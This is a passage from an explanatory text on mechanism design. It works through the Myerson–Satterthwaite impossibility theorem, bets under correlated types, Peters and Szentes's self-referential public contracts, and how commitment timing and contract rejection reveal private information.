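The odds of each type also matter. In the example with costs of 0 or 80 and values of 20 or 100, if each trader is eager with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, efficient trade is worth 25.6 on average. That is exactly what the eager types must receive on average to be honest, so the original prices work. A buyer who poses as reluctant loses the trade whenever the seller is reluctant too, which is more likely when eager sellers are rarer.

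Efficiency may also depend on who owns the good at the start. Myerson reverses the roles, so that the owner values the good at 20 or 100 and the buyer values it at 0 or 80. A fixed price of 50 now achieves every worthwhile trade, because the only pair that can gain from trading is an owner who values the good at 20 and a buyer who values it at 80. The people and their valuations are the same, but the punishment of no trade now leaves the good with the former buyer, which changes what each type can get by refusing.

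### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

With two valuations on each side, an eager buyer can only tell a big lie, and a big lie carries a serious risk of losing the trade. If every value in between is also possible, she can understate her valuation slightly and risk very little. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that full efficiency is then always out of reach. Their theorem assumes that:

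- the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent, and each trader knows only their own;
- each valuation can fall anywhere in an interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap;
- both traders care only about their expected gain, measured in money;
- each can refuse to take part after learning their own valuation, and no outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining game has an equilibrium in which the good changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller. A commitment game is one such bargaining game, whatever devices it allows. The smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible is

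∫ F(t)(1 − G(t)) dt,

where F(t) is the probability that the seller's cost is below t and G(t) the probability that the buyer's value is. The integral runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest possible cost. It is positive whenever the two intervals overlap.

In their main example, both valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and efficient trade produces an average gain of 1/6. Under an efficient plan, a buyer with value v trades with probability v, the chance that the seller's valuation is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value could pretend to have value v and gain the difference whenever she traded, so to keep buyers honest, their expected payoff must rise with v at rate v. Adding this up from 0 shows that a buyer with value v must expect at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 across buyers. Sellers also need an average of 1/6. The plan would have to provide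 1/3 in total, twice what trade produces, so it needs a subsidy of 1/6.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that under the best sustainable plan in this example, the bargainers trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. The average joint gain is then 9/64 (about 0.141), compared with 1/6 (about 0.167) if every worthwhile trade took place. The bargainers lose nearly 44% of the worthwhile trades but less than 16% of the gains, because the lost trades are the least valuable ones.

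Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had studied a simple game that achieves this. Both traders name a price at the same time, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least the seller's. In one equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks for ⅔c + ¼, and a buyer with value v offers ⅔v + 1/12. With a cost of 0.3 and a value of 0.6, the seller asks for 0.45, the buyer offers about 0.48, and they trade. If the cost is 0.4 instead, the seller asks for about 0.52 and they don't trade, although both would have gained from a price of 0.5. They trade exactly when v exceeds c by at least 1/4, so more elaborate conditional commitments cannot raise the joint gain.

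Commitments compare well with a broker who maximises his own profit. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that such a broker, if he controlled the trade, would allow it only if the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost by at least 1/2. The joint gain, including his profit, would then be only 1/12.

### How large the loss can be

The theorem shows that some gains are lost, but the loss may be tiny. Suppose each trader in the example with costs of 0 or 60 and values of 40 or 100 also has a one-in-a-million chance of a valuation somewhere in between. The theorem then applies, but the traders can keep the old plan and lose only the occasional trade that involves a rare type. Myerson and Satterthwaite warn that their result fails when valuations can take only two values. In their counterexample, the seller's cost is 1 or 4, the buyer's value is 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 is efficient.

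The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem assumes continuous valuations, but real prices come in whole cents. *How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?* used a computer to search for efficient mechanisms in trades with a limited number of possible valuations. The impossibility appeared to hold generally when there were many possible valuations, but efficient mechanisms existed surprisingly often in examples with realistic valuations.

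For independent valuations, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best plan compatible with truth-telling and voluntary participation always preserves at least half of the efficient gains. Earlier work had guaranteed only about 32%. Liu and colleagues also construct valuations for which the best plan loses a share of the gains arbitrarily close to half, so if this recent proof holds up, the guarantee of one half cannot be improved. In the two examples here, the plan with q = 5/6 preserves about 95% of the gains, and the 1/4 rule preserves about 84%.

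A single fixed price, which requires no claims about valuations, can also capture much of the gain from trade. McAfee (2007) found in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that the best fixed price loses at most half of the efficient gain if the median seller's cost is lower than the median buyer's value. With both valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, a fixed price of ½ yields an average gain of 1/8, three quarters of the efficient amount. In the example with two types on each side, the best fixed price yields 30 out of 35.

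Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result also depends on their assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader whether or not they have the good. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) instead let traders want the good more as they become richer. They show that efficient trade is then possible if the traders' preferences do not respond too strongly to their private information.

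### What changes when the types are correlated

So far, the two traders' valuations have been independent. If they are correlated, the buyer's beliefs about the seller's valuation depend on her own, and a mechanism can exploit this by making her bet on the seller's valuation. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, characterised the auctions in which correlation allows the seller to earn as much as if he knew every bidder's valuation.

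To see how the bets would work in the trade with costs of 0 or 80 and values of 20 or 100, suppose both traders are eager with probability 0.3, both are reluctant with probability 0.3, and each mixed case has probability 0.2. An eager buyer then thinks the seller is eager with probability 0.6, and a reluctant buyer thinks so with probability 0.4. If the price is 50 when both are eager, 20 when only the seller is, and 80 when only the buyer is, an eager buyer expects to gain 38 by being honest and 48 by posing as reluctant.

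Now suppose that anyone who claims to be reluctant must also bet with an outsider, paying 30 if the other trader claims to be eager and receiving 20 if the other trader claims to be reluctant. A truly reluctant buyer breaks even on average, since 0.4 × 30 = 0.6 × 20. An eager buyer who poses as reluctant loses 10 on average, because she is more likely to have to pay. This loss cancels her gain from lying, and slightly higher stakes would make honesty strictly better. The seller's bet works the same way. The traders make every worthwhile trade, and the outsider breaks even on average.

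In an auction, the seller can take the other side of the bets because he has no type to misreport. Two bargainers with devices have no such outsider. If they take each other's bets, the two bets cancel when both claim to be reluctant, and a reluctant buyer would refuse because she would have to pay an eager seller 50 for a good that she values at 20.

No other payments between the two traders can sustain the efficient plan at these odds either. We need only consider plans that treat both sides alike, since averaging any other plan with its mirror image produces one that does. Let a reluctant buyer pay x to an eager seller, and let an eager buyer pay 100 − x to a reluctant seller. The reluctant buyer accepts only if x is at most 20. An eager buyer expects 0.6 × 50 + 0.4x from honesty and 0.6 × (100 − x) from lying, so she is honest only if x is at least 30.

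The opposite correlation would help. If each mixed case had probability 0.3 and each matching case 0.2, the original prices would work without any bets, and honesty and lying would both be worth 32 to an eager trader. *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (McAfee and Reny, 1992) likewise found an efficient solution to two-person bargaining under certain conditions on the distribution of types.

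The problem is easier with more players, because they can settle one another's bets. But a player who profits when someone else appears to have lied may misreport her own type to create that appearance. Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, identified the condition under which payments among the players can always overcome this incentive. With three or more players, almost every correlated distribution satisfies the condition if no player has too many types compared with the others. It fails when there are two players with equally many types. In their example with two buyers and two sellers, even a very slight correlation can make efficient trade possible.

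If the correlation is slight, however, the bets must be very large. Suppose an eager buyer puts the chance of an eager seller at 0.51 and a reluctant buyer puts it at 0.49. The bet that keeps the eager buyer honest then costs the loser about 140 and pays the winner about 135. A buyer who values the good at 20 would have to risk seven times that amount, and she may not have the money or may not want to take the risk. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) reports an earlier proof, by Robert, that the seller cannot extract the full surplus if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk.

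The bets also work only if a buyer's beliefs reveal his valuation. In the example, anyone who thinks the seller is eager with probability 0.6 must value the good at 100. But two buyers with the same information about the seller might value the good differently, and then any bet that is fair to one is fair to the other. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) traces Cremer and McLean's result to a choice of models that makes such buyers look like a rare exception.

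## What happens if a player's commitment reveals their type?

In the devices behind Forges's theorem, a player who refuses the agreed plan must choose a fallback action without seeing the opponent's claimed type. This is hard to ensure if commitments are public. A firm that publishes its pricing rule reveals something about its costs to competitors, and a competitor that has turned down a cartel can still read the rule. Peters and Szentes found that commitments everyone can read generally sustain fewer outcomes than a mechanism designer could.

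### Contracts written in the language of arithmetic

In Peters and Szentes's model, each player signs a contract, which is a finite text in a formal language that can express statements about whole numbers. Each such text can be given its own whole number, called its *code*. A contract takes the codes of the other players' contracts and returns the set of actions its owner may choose from. This set can contain one action, several or all of them.

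With two players, a contract is a statement φ(n, a) about two numbers. Its owner may take action a against a contract with code n exactly when φ(n, a) is true. For example, the following contract prescribes action 0 against even codes and action 1 against odd ones:

(a = 0 or a = 1) and there is a whole number z such that 2z = n + a.

If n is 7, the owner has to take action 1, because 7 + 1 is even and 7 + 0 is not.

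All players sign at the same time. The contracts then become public, and each player chooses an action that her contract permits. Peters and Szentes call an equilibrium of this game a *contract equilibrium*.

Peters and Szentes could have used computer programs, as Tennenholtz did, but a program may run forever without choosing an action. A statement about numbers is either true or false, even if nobody can work out which. The language also lets a contract set conditions on what another contract does, regardless of its wording, so it can treat two contracts with the same effect alike. The contracts that Peters and Szentes need for their equilibria are simple enough for a computer to carry out.

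### How a contract can refer to itself

To sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player needs a contract that cooperates with copies of itself and defects against everything else. The contract generally can't do this by including its own code as a number n, as in "cooperate if the other contract's code is n, otherwise defect", because changing n changes the contract's text and therefore its code.

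Peters and Szentes solve this with a template that contains a blank, marked x:

"Cooperate if the other contract's code equals the code of the text you get by writing x in the blank of the text with code x. Otherwise defect."

The template is not yet a contract, because of the blank, but it is a text and so has a code. Suppose that its code is 812. Writing 812 in the blank produces a contract, C:

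"Cooperate if the other contract's code equals the code of the text you get by writing 812 in the blank of the text with code 812. Otherwise defect."

To apply C, one looks up the text with code 812, which is the template. Writing 812 in the template's blank gives C. C therefore requires the other contract to have the same code as C, and since no two texts share a code, the other contract must be C. The code of C is a number other than 812, and it does not have to appear in C's text.

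The same method works for contracts that refer to one another. If two players have different roles, each contract can contain two blanks, one for the code of each template. If players have private types, a contract can list one expected code for each type of the other player and give a different response to each. Any code not on the list triggers a punishment.

### Why a punishment cannot follow every deviation

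A contract that can read the deviator's contract may still be unable to choose the worst possible response to it. Suppose the firm that faces a price war in either the north or the south can now choose where to sell. It still earns 0 if the rival picks its region and 4 otherwise. The rival would like a contract that reads the firm's contract and starts the price war wherever the firm will sell.

No such contract exists, because whatever contract the rival signs, the firm can sign one that computes which region the rival's contract selects when given the code of the firm's contract, and has the firm sell in the other region. The rival's contract must select some region for that code, so the firm earns 4.

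Peters and Szentes used a self-referential contract to prove a lemma that extends this to every game. For any contracts the other players sign, there is a set of punishing actions, P, that the deviator can combine with any commitment she chooses.

A player restricted to a set must still choose an action from it, and can do so in response to the deviation. The rival does better with a contract that leaves both regions open. If the firm then binds itself to the north, the rival can see this and start the price war there. If the firm also leaves both regions open, the rival can hold the firm to 2 by tossing a coin.

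### The conditions when players have types

Types may sign the same contract or different ones. Let K be a group of player 2's types that sign the same contract. When the contracts become public, player 1 learns which group player 2 belongs to, but not which type within it. As before, x₁(t) is the payoff player 1 expects from the plan if her type is t. q(K | t) is the probability she assigns to group K, and E[ · | t, K] is her average over the types in K.

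A plan has to deter player 1 from signing the contract meant for another of her types. Let R(t′, K) be the set of actions that the contract of type t′ permits against group K, and let σ(t′, s) be what player 2 does against that contract when his type is s. The condition is

x₁(t) ≥ Σ_K q(K | t) · max over a in R(t′, K) of E[u₁(a, σ(t′, s); t, s) | t, K] for all types t and t′.

This constraint is stronger than the truth-telling constraint because player 1 can use what she has learned about player 2 in any choice the contract leaves her. When t′ = t, it also requires her to be willing to take the agreed action after signing her own contract.

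The plan also has to deter her from signing an unexpected contract. Such a contract amounts to a commitment f, which binds her to a set of actions f(K) against each group K. Player 2 responds with τ_f(s), which he has to choose from the punishment set P for his group. The condition is

x₁(t) ≥ Σ_K q(K | t) · max over a in f(K) of E[u₁(a, τ_f(s); t, s) | t, K] for every type t and every commitment f.

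Peters and Szentes proved that a plan is a contract equilibrium exactly when there are groups, permitted actions and punishments that meet both conditions for every player. They state the theorem for players who do not randomise, but it also holds if players randomise when choosing their final actions.

In Forges's version of the second condition, the deviator must choose one action against all of player 2's types, so the maximum is taken once, over the whole sum. Here she can choose a different action for each group of types she recognises, so the maximum is taken for each group separately, inside the sum. A sum of separate maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, so if player 2's punishment stays the same, refusing is at least as attractive as before.

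If all of player 2's types sign the same contract, the deviator learns nothing. But player 1 also learns nothing if she complies, so her action cannot depend on player 2's type. *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (Szentes, 2015) reviews the published version of the theorem and describes an equivalent kind of designer, who collects messages in public. A player who refuses to take part can then let his action depend on what the others have reported.

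### A plan that fails because the contract reveals the type

In the game between Row and Column described earlier, each type of Row had an unproductive action that held Column to 0 even if he knew her type. Revealing her type therefore did no harm. Peters and Szentes change the payoffs so that she has no such action. Row again has two equally likely types, Column has no private information, and Row's payoff comes first:

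| | Column plays b1 | Column plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Type t1 plays a1** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **Type t1 plays a2** | 0, 4 | 2, −1 |
| **Type t2 plays a1** | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| **Type t2 plays a2** | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The players would like to take (a1, b1) when the type is t1 and (a2, b2) when it is t2, so that each always earns 3. A mechanism designer can arrange this by asking Row for her type and telling both players what to do. Row has no reason to lie, since either type would earn 2 instead of 3 by claiming to be the other.

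Column also has no reason to refuse, as long as he does not learn Row's type. Row can punish him by taking a2 if her type is t1 and a1 if it is t2. He then earns 4 against t1 and −1 against t2 if he plays b1, and the reverse if he plays b2, so he expects 1.5 either way. Row cannot push him lower. If she takes a1 with probability π₁ as t1 and π₂ as t2, his expected payoffs from b1 and b2 sum to 5 + 2π₁ − 2π₂, which is at least 3, so one of them is at least 1.5. Column can punish Row by playing b1 and b2 with equal probability, which holds each of her types to 1. The plan is therefore incentive compatible and interim individually rational, and the devices in Forges's theorem can sustain it.

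Public contracts cannot. The plan requires Column to play b1 against t1 and b2 against t2, so Row's two types have to sign different contracts. Column can then sign a contract that leaves both his actions open, read Row's contract and choose his best reply. Suppose he finds that her type is t1 and she punishes him by taking a1 with probability π. His expected payoffs are

4 − π from b1, and 5π − 1 from b2.

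Column does well with b1 if π is small and with b2 if π is large. Row does him the most harm at π = 5/6, where both actions give him 19/6 (about 3.17). The calculation for t2 is the same with the actions reversed. Column can therefore secure at least 19/6 by refusing, but he gets only 3 under the plan.

Row could hide her type by signing the same contract whatever her type, but then Column's action could not depend on it. For example, if the contracts had Column play b1 and both types of Row play a1, he would earn 3 half the time and −1 half the time, an average of 1. That is less than the 1.5 he can secure without knowing her type.

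The four-part devices can sustain the plan because they are too limited to let Column refuse and still make use of Row's type.

### How secrecy can help

If everyone knows Row's type from the start, Kalai and colleagues' theorem implies that each player must get at least their minmax payoff. Column's minmax payoff is 19/6 whichever type Row has, which is more than 3, so no devices can give both players 3.

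Row can get at most 2.5 when her type is public. When her type is t1, for instance, the players can play (a1, b1) with probability 5/6 and (a2, b1) with probability 1/6. This gives Row 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 and Column 5/6 × 3 + 1/6 × 4 = 19/6. If Row's type is private and Column must decide whether to refuse before learning it, they can agree on 3 each. Row gains 1/2 from secrecy, Column loses 1/6, and their total payoff rises from 17/3 to 6.

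Hidden valuations had the opposite effect on the two traders, who lost gains they could have shared if their valuations had been public, because eager traders could lie. In this game, players gain nothing by lying, and Column's ignorance makes him easier to punish.

Revealing information can also make refusal less attractive. *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* (Celik and Peters, 2014) studies contracts that cannot enforce punishments, so after a disagreement everyone plays the base game as well as they can. A player who refuses then plays against people who have revealed something about their types and who know that he has learned it. On average, this can leave him worse off than playing with his original beliefs. In this setting, contracts that reveal types can sustain outcomes that a designer with equally limited powers cannot.

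### Types that sign the same contract

A player can also reveal part of her private information. Peters and Szentes illustrate this by adding a type t3 to the previous game and making all three types equally likely. Types t1 and t2 sign the same contract, while t3 signs a different one. Column then learns whether he faces t3, but he cannot tell t1 from t2.

The payoffs printed in 2009 do not support the equilibrium, because t1 and t2 would both gain by signing t3's contract. Exchanging the rows of t3's payoff table repairs the example:

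| | Column plays b1 | Column plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Type t3 plays a1** | 0, 4 | 2, 2.75 |
| **Type t3 plays a2** | −2, −2 | 4, −1 |

The players can now use the following contracts:

- Types t1 and t2 sign a contract that leaves both a1 and a2 open.
- Type t3 signs a contract that requires a1 if Column's contract has the expected code, and a2 otherwise.
- Column signs a contract that requires b2 if Row's contract is the one meant for t3, and leaves both b1 and b2 open otherwise.

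When Column sees the contract that t1 and t2 share, he and Row both play each of their two actions with equal probability. Types t1 and t2 each expect a payoff of 1 from either action, and Column expects 2.5 from either of his. When Column sees t3's contract, the players play (a1, b2), which gives a payoff of 2 to Row and 2.75 to Column.

No type of Row gains by signing another type's contract. Type t3 would expect only 1 if she signed the shared contract. If t1 or t2 signed t3's contract, she would have to take a1 against b2 and earn −1 or 0 instead of 1. Column also doesn't gain by leaving his own choice open. He would still expect 2.5 against the shared contract, but t3 would punish him with a2, and he could then earn at most −1.

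The equilibrium requires types t1 and t2 to share a contract. If Column knew that he faced t1 and that she was choosing her actions with equal probability, he would expect 3.5 from b1 and 1.5 from b2. He would then always play b1, Row would respond with a1, and the equilibrium would break down. But type t3 gains by revealing her type, because Column's action can then depend on it.

### When revealing a type costs nothing

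In both of these games, Column's payoff depends on Row's type, so learning Row's type helps him choose an action. Public contracts lose this disadvantage if types are statistically independent and nobody's payoff depends on anyone else's type (independent private values). Peters and Szentes proved that in such games, public contracts can sustain every outcome that a mechanism designer can implement.

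To see why, take a plan that a designer can implement and let each type sign its own contract. If the players comply, their contracts give them no choice, so a player can imitate another type only by signing that type's contract, which is the same lie that the designer's plan already deters.

It remains to deter player 1 from refusing. Let τ(b | s) be the probability that the designer's punishment makes player 2 take action b when his type is s. Before player 1 learns anything about s, the probability that she faces b is

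g(b) = Σₛ q(s) · τ(b | s).

Because the types are independent, q(s) and therefore g are the same whatever player 1's own type is. Player 2 can replace the original punishment with one that draws his action from g regardless of his type. Since player 1's payoff does not depend on s, her best reply to the original punishment was worth

max over a of Σ_b g(b) · u₁(a, b; t),

and the new punishment gives her the same amount. If she now learns s from player 2's contract, she learns nothing about which action he will take or what it will be worth to her. Her best reply is the same for every s, so refusing is worth exactly what it was worth under the designer's plan.

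The proof uses both assumptions. If player 1's payoff depended on s, as Column's depends on Row's type, then learning s could help her even if player 2's behaviour did not depend on it. If the types were correlated, her beliefs about s would vary with her own type, and there might be no single g that reproduces the original punishment for all her types.

In the general proof, player 2's contract leaves all his actions open, and he draws his punishment from g after player 1 has refused. By then he may not want to carry it out. The theorem requires only a Bayesian equilibrium, which does not restrict how players behave after a deviation that nobody is expected to make. The problem disappears if the punishment is a single action, because a contract can then bind him to it.

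This is the case for the two traders. In the example with costs of 0 or 60, values of 40 or 100 and efficient prices of 50, 40 and 60, an eager seller expects 45 if he is honest. He would average 50 if he claimed to be reluctant only when the buyer is eager, because he would sell to an eager buyer at 60 and a reluctant one at 40. Since contracts are public, he can write one that depends on the buyer's. But its code would not match either of the codes that her contract accepts from a seller, so she would pay nothing and he could not profit from learning her valuation.

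Peters and Szentes add that the same is true of some games without private values. In a trading problem, for example, being excluded from trade may be worse for a player than trading, whatever she learns about the others.

### Firms that learn types from their customers

Economists have also studied commitments by *principals*, who have no private information but deal with *agents* who do. The principals might be firms and the agents their customers. Szentes lets each principal's contract depend on the other principals' contracts and on messages from the agents.

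In one of his examples, two firms can each produce a good at no cost and charge a whole-number price from 0 to 10. A single consumer wants one good. If she is of type A, she values firm 1's good at 9 and firm 2's at 8.5, and if she is of type B, these values are reversed. Both types are equally likely. If the firms set prices independently, they earn at most 2 between them. They can earn 9 with the following contracts:

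| | Consumer reports A | Consumer reports B | Other firm's contract is unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 charges** | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| **Firm 2 charges** | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The consumer reports her type honestly and pays 9 for the good she prefers. If either firm signs a different contract, the other gives its good away. The consumer's two valuations differ by only 0.5, so the deviating firm cannot then sell at any positive whole-number price.

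Szentes shows that when each agent deals with only one principal, principals can use contracts that depend on other contracts to reproduce the outcome a monopolist would choose. He concludes that the law should prohibit such contracts in these markets. He cites as evidence a study of two supermarket chains in North Carolina, where one chain's promise to match the other's prices led to coordinated prices that harmed consumers.

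As in Peters and Szentes's model, one fixed punishment is enough however a principal deviates. But principals have no types for their contracts to reveal, and the agents send their messages privately after the contracts are in place. The difficulty is that agents can tell different principals different things. Suppose two principals each choose between two actions, and an agent earns 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. If both principals are supposed to take the action that corresponds to her type, she gains nothing by telling them the same lie, but she gains 1 by lying to only one of them. Szentes therefore needs a stronger truth-telling constraint that also rules out inconsistent reports.

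### Keeping agents partly in the dark

Principals may be unable to read one another's contracts. *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games* (2021) describes models in which agents tell each principal what the others have offered. If a firm undercuts a cartel, for example, its customers can tell the other firms, whose contracts then impose a punishment.

This gives a principal a reason to control what each agent knows. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) allows principals to commit to telling different agents different things about how their mechanisms work. For example, an auctioneer might reveal the reserve price, the lowest price she will accept, to only one bidder. Such *private disclosures* change the set of sustainable outcomes in two ways.

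Private disclosures can make a principal harder to punish. Attar and colleagues construct a game between two principals with directly opposed interests. Without private disclosures, the agents can coordinate their reports to hold one principal to the lowest payoff in the game. If she privately tells one agent how her mechanism will respond to the reports, that agent's interests become aligned with hers. He no longer helps punish her, and she can guarantee herself strictly more. An equilibrium that relies on the punishment may therefore fail once principals can make private disclosures. Attar and colleagues note that this still holds if principals can condition their commitments on one another's.

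Private disclosures can also sustain new outcomes. In another of their examples, two principals want to coordinate their decisions with each other and with the agents' types. The agents have to carry information about the first principal's decision to the second, but they would misuse that information if they understood it. The first principal can avoid this by splitting the information between them. For instance, she could toss a coin and tell one agent the result, then tell the other the same result if her decision is X and the opposite result if it is Y. Each agent sees only a fair coin toss, but the second principal can compare their reports and work out the decision. Ordinary mechanisms cannot achieve this coordination, however complicated the messages they allow.

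These results leave the limits on public contracts in place. In Attar and colleagues' model, the principals have no types and the agents take no actions of their own, so a principal hides how her mechanism works, whereas Row's problem was that her contract revealed her type to the player she might have to punish.

Attar and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Michael Peters and Troncoso-Valverde that addresses that difficulty more directly. Each player commits to a mechanism and sends an encrypted message about her type before she sees the other players' mechanisms. She does not yet know whether she will have to help punish someone, and she cannot change her message once she finds out. The punishment can therefore depend on her type even if she would no longer want to report it honestly. With enough players, this proposal can sustain every plan that is incentive compatible and individually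 rational in the mechanism designer's sense.

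## Does it matter when players commit, and what does a refusal reveal?

So far, we have assumed that players know their types when they choose their devices. Sometimes they can commit before they learn their types. For example, two firms that sign a supply contract for next year may not yet know what the goods will cost to make or what they will be worth. In other cases, players can still refuse late in the negotiation, after they have learned something about one another.

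### Committing before the types are known

Suppose the seller, whose cost is 0 or 80, and the buyer, whose value is 20 or 100, submit their devices before either learns their type. Each device has a blank where its owner later enters a claimed type. A trader who refuses at this stage loses the trade whatever her type turns out to be, so she compares no deal with her average payoff over both types. The truth-telling constraint stays the same because she still makes her claim after learning her type.

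As before, an efficient plan must give an eager trader at least 40 more than a reluctant one. But traders who commit ex ante can accept a plan in which reluctant types expect a loss. If an eager trader expects e and a reluctant one expects e − 40, the two traders together expect 2e − 40 on average. This must equal the 35 that efficient trade produces, so e is 37.5 and a reluctant trader expects −2.5.

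The traders get these payoffs with a price of 50 when both are eager, 25 when only the seller is, and 75 when only the buyer is:

| Buyer's value | Expected payoff from honesty | Expected payoff from lying |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | ½ × 50 + ½ × 25 = 37.5 | ½ × 75 = 37.5 |
| **20** | ½ × (−5) = −2.5 | ½ × (−30) + ½ × (−55) = −42.5 |

The seller's payoffs mirror these. Each trader expects 17.5 before learning a valuation, so both accept, and every worthwhile trade takes place. But a buyer who learns she values the good at 20 has to pay an eager seller 25 for it. She would withdraw if she could. If the traders have to allow for that, the most they can gain is again 33⅓.

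The same approach works when both valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a buyer with value v to report it honestly, he must expect a gain of v²/2 plus a constant, which cannot be negative if every buyer is free to refuse. If both traders commit before learning their valuations, the constant can be −1/12 for each, and the plan needs no outside subsidy. Each trader expects to gain 1/12 at that point, although buyers who turn out to have a value below about 0.41 will regret having signed.

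*Incentives and Incomplete Information* (d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1979) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that money is worth the same to everyone in every situation, and that the players' beliefs about one another meet a compatibility condition, which independent types satisfy. Payments among the players can then make honesty optimal while they carry out the most valuable decision, without any outside money. The players must be unable to withdraw once they know their types.

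Their method, which Kenneth Arrow also proposed, charges each player for the average effect of her claim on the others. If the buyer claims a value of 100 instead of 20, the seller has to deliver even when his cost is 80. This costs him 40 on average, so the buyer pays 40 more. The additional trades are worth 50 on average to a buyer who values the good at 100, and only 10 to one who values it at 20, so neither wants to lie. A seller who claims a cost of 0 instead of 80 adds trades worth 10 on average to the buyer, so he receives 10 more. Prices of 50, 10 and 40 produce these differences. The seller receives the buyer's charge but can't influence it, so it doesn't affect his honesty.

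Honesty is optimal only on average under these prices. A buyer who knew the seller was eager would claim a value of 20 and pay 10 instead of 50. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet also considered payments that make honesty optimal whatever the others claim, but those payments generally don't balance.

Early commitment also solves the correlated example in which two traders could not settle each other's bets. There, each trader thought the other was the same type with probability 0.6. Prices of 50, 30 and 70 give an eager buyer 42 whether she is honest or lies, and a reluctant buyer −4. Before learning their types, each trader expects 19, so together they expect the full 38 that efficient trade produces. *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, by d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, gives a broader condition on beliefs under which balanced payments can make honesty optimal.

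In some games, early commitment adds nothing. In the first game between Row and Column, Column can earn at most 3.5 because Row's two types can always secure at least 2 in total. If Row has to decide before she knows her type, her average payoff must be at least 1, so Column can still earn at most 3.5.

### When a refusal makes the contract void

When players know their types, the devices in Forges's theorem automatically punish a refusal, even when this hurts the devices' owners. Many real agreements cannot punish refusal automatically. If a firm declines to join a cartel, or a government declines to sign a treaty, there may be no contract, and everyone then does what is best for themselves.

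A Bayesian Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that no player would want to carry out. A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* requires players to act in their own interest even after a deviation, given what they then believe, and to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. For example, a firm in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium can threaten to flood the market if its rival refuses to join a cartel, so that the rival earns nothing. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the firm must instead respond to a refusal with the output that maximises its own profit, given what it has inferred about the rival's costs.

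Celik and Peters (2011), in *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism*, found that this gives a contract an additional purpose: the players' decisions to accept or reject it reveal information, which changes what each would earn without it. In their example, with the numbers scaled up by 100, two firms make the same good and sell it at a price of 100 minus their total output. Firm 1's cost per unit is 70. Firm 2's cost is 65 or 100 with equal probability, and only firm 2 knows which. At a cost of 100 it never pays to produce. If the firms compete without a cartel, the result depends on firm 1's beliefs:

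| Firm 1's belief about firm 2's cost | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output if its cost is 65 | Firm 1's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 65 | 8.33 | 13.33 | 69.44 |
| 65 or 100, equally likely | 12.14 | 11.43 | 147.45 |
| Certainly 100 | 15 | 10 | 225 |

Now an outsider proposes a cartel in which firm 1 shuts down, while firm 2 produces its monopoly output of 17.5 and pays firm 1 69.44. Both firms decide at the same time whether to accept, and each then sees what the other decided. If firm 2's cost is 65, it earns 306.25 − 69.44 = 236.81 by accepting. If it rejected, it would earn only 100, because firm 1 would think firm 2's cost was 100. If firm 2's cost is 100, it would lose money under the cartel, so it rejects. Firm 1 then has the market to itself and earns 225.

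Firm 1 expects ½ × 69.44 + ½ × 225 = 147.22 if it accepts. It expects the same if it rejects, because it would still see firm 2's decision, infer the cost and compete on that basis. It therefore has no reason to reject.

No contract that both types of firm 2 accept can hold firm 1 to 147.22. Because both types accept, acceptance reveals nothing about firm 2's type, so firm 1 could reject the contract, compete with its original beliefs and earn 147.45.

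Firm 1 earns less when it learns firm 2's cost because firm 2 knows that firm 1 has learned it. If firm 1 learned the cost secretly, it would expect to earn 155.61, since it could adjust its output while a low-cost firm 2 continued to produce 11.43. When the cost is revealed openly, a low-cost firm 2 expects firm 1 to produce less, so it raises its own output to 13.33. Firm 1 loses slightly more from this increase than it gains from the information.

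Partial information can reduce firm 1's payoff further. Suppose a contract leaves the high-cost type indifferent, and it accepts a quarter of the time. When firm 1 sees an acceptance, it puts the probability of a low cost at 0.8 and would earn 100 by competing. Acceptance has probability 5/8, so firm 1 expects 5/8 × 100 + 3/8 × 225 = 146.88 from refusing. Celik and Peters prove that no contract can reduce this payoff further, because firm 1 can always refuse and its updated beliefs must average to its original belief. If firm 1 had started with a probability of 0.8 or more, revealing information would not have reduced its payoff.

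### Revealing a type and still signing

A player who reveals her type by rejecting a contract also loses the contract. The cartel loses little from this, because a firm with a cost of 100 would not produce anyway. In other cases, the players would like to reveal information and still be bound by a contract.

The reciprocal contracts that Celik and Peters later studied make this possible. Each player's contract contains a statement about her type and a list that assigns a mechanism to every combination of statements. If all the lists match, the mechanism for the players' actual statements takes effect. Otherwise the contracts are void, but everyone has already read the statements.

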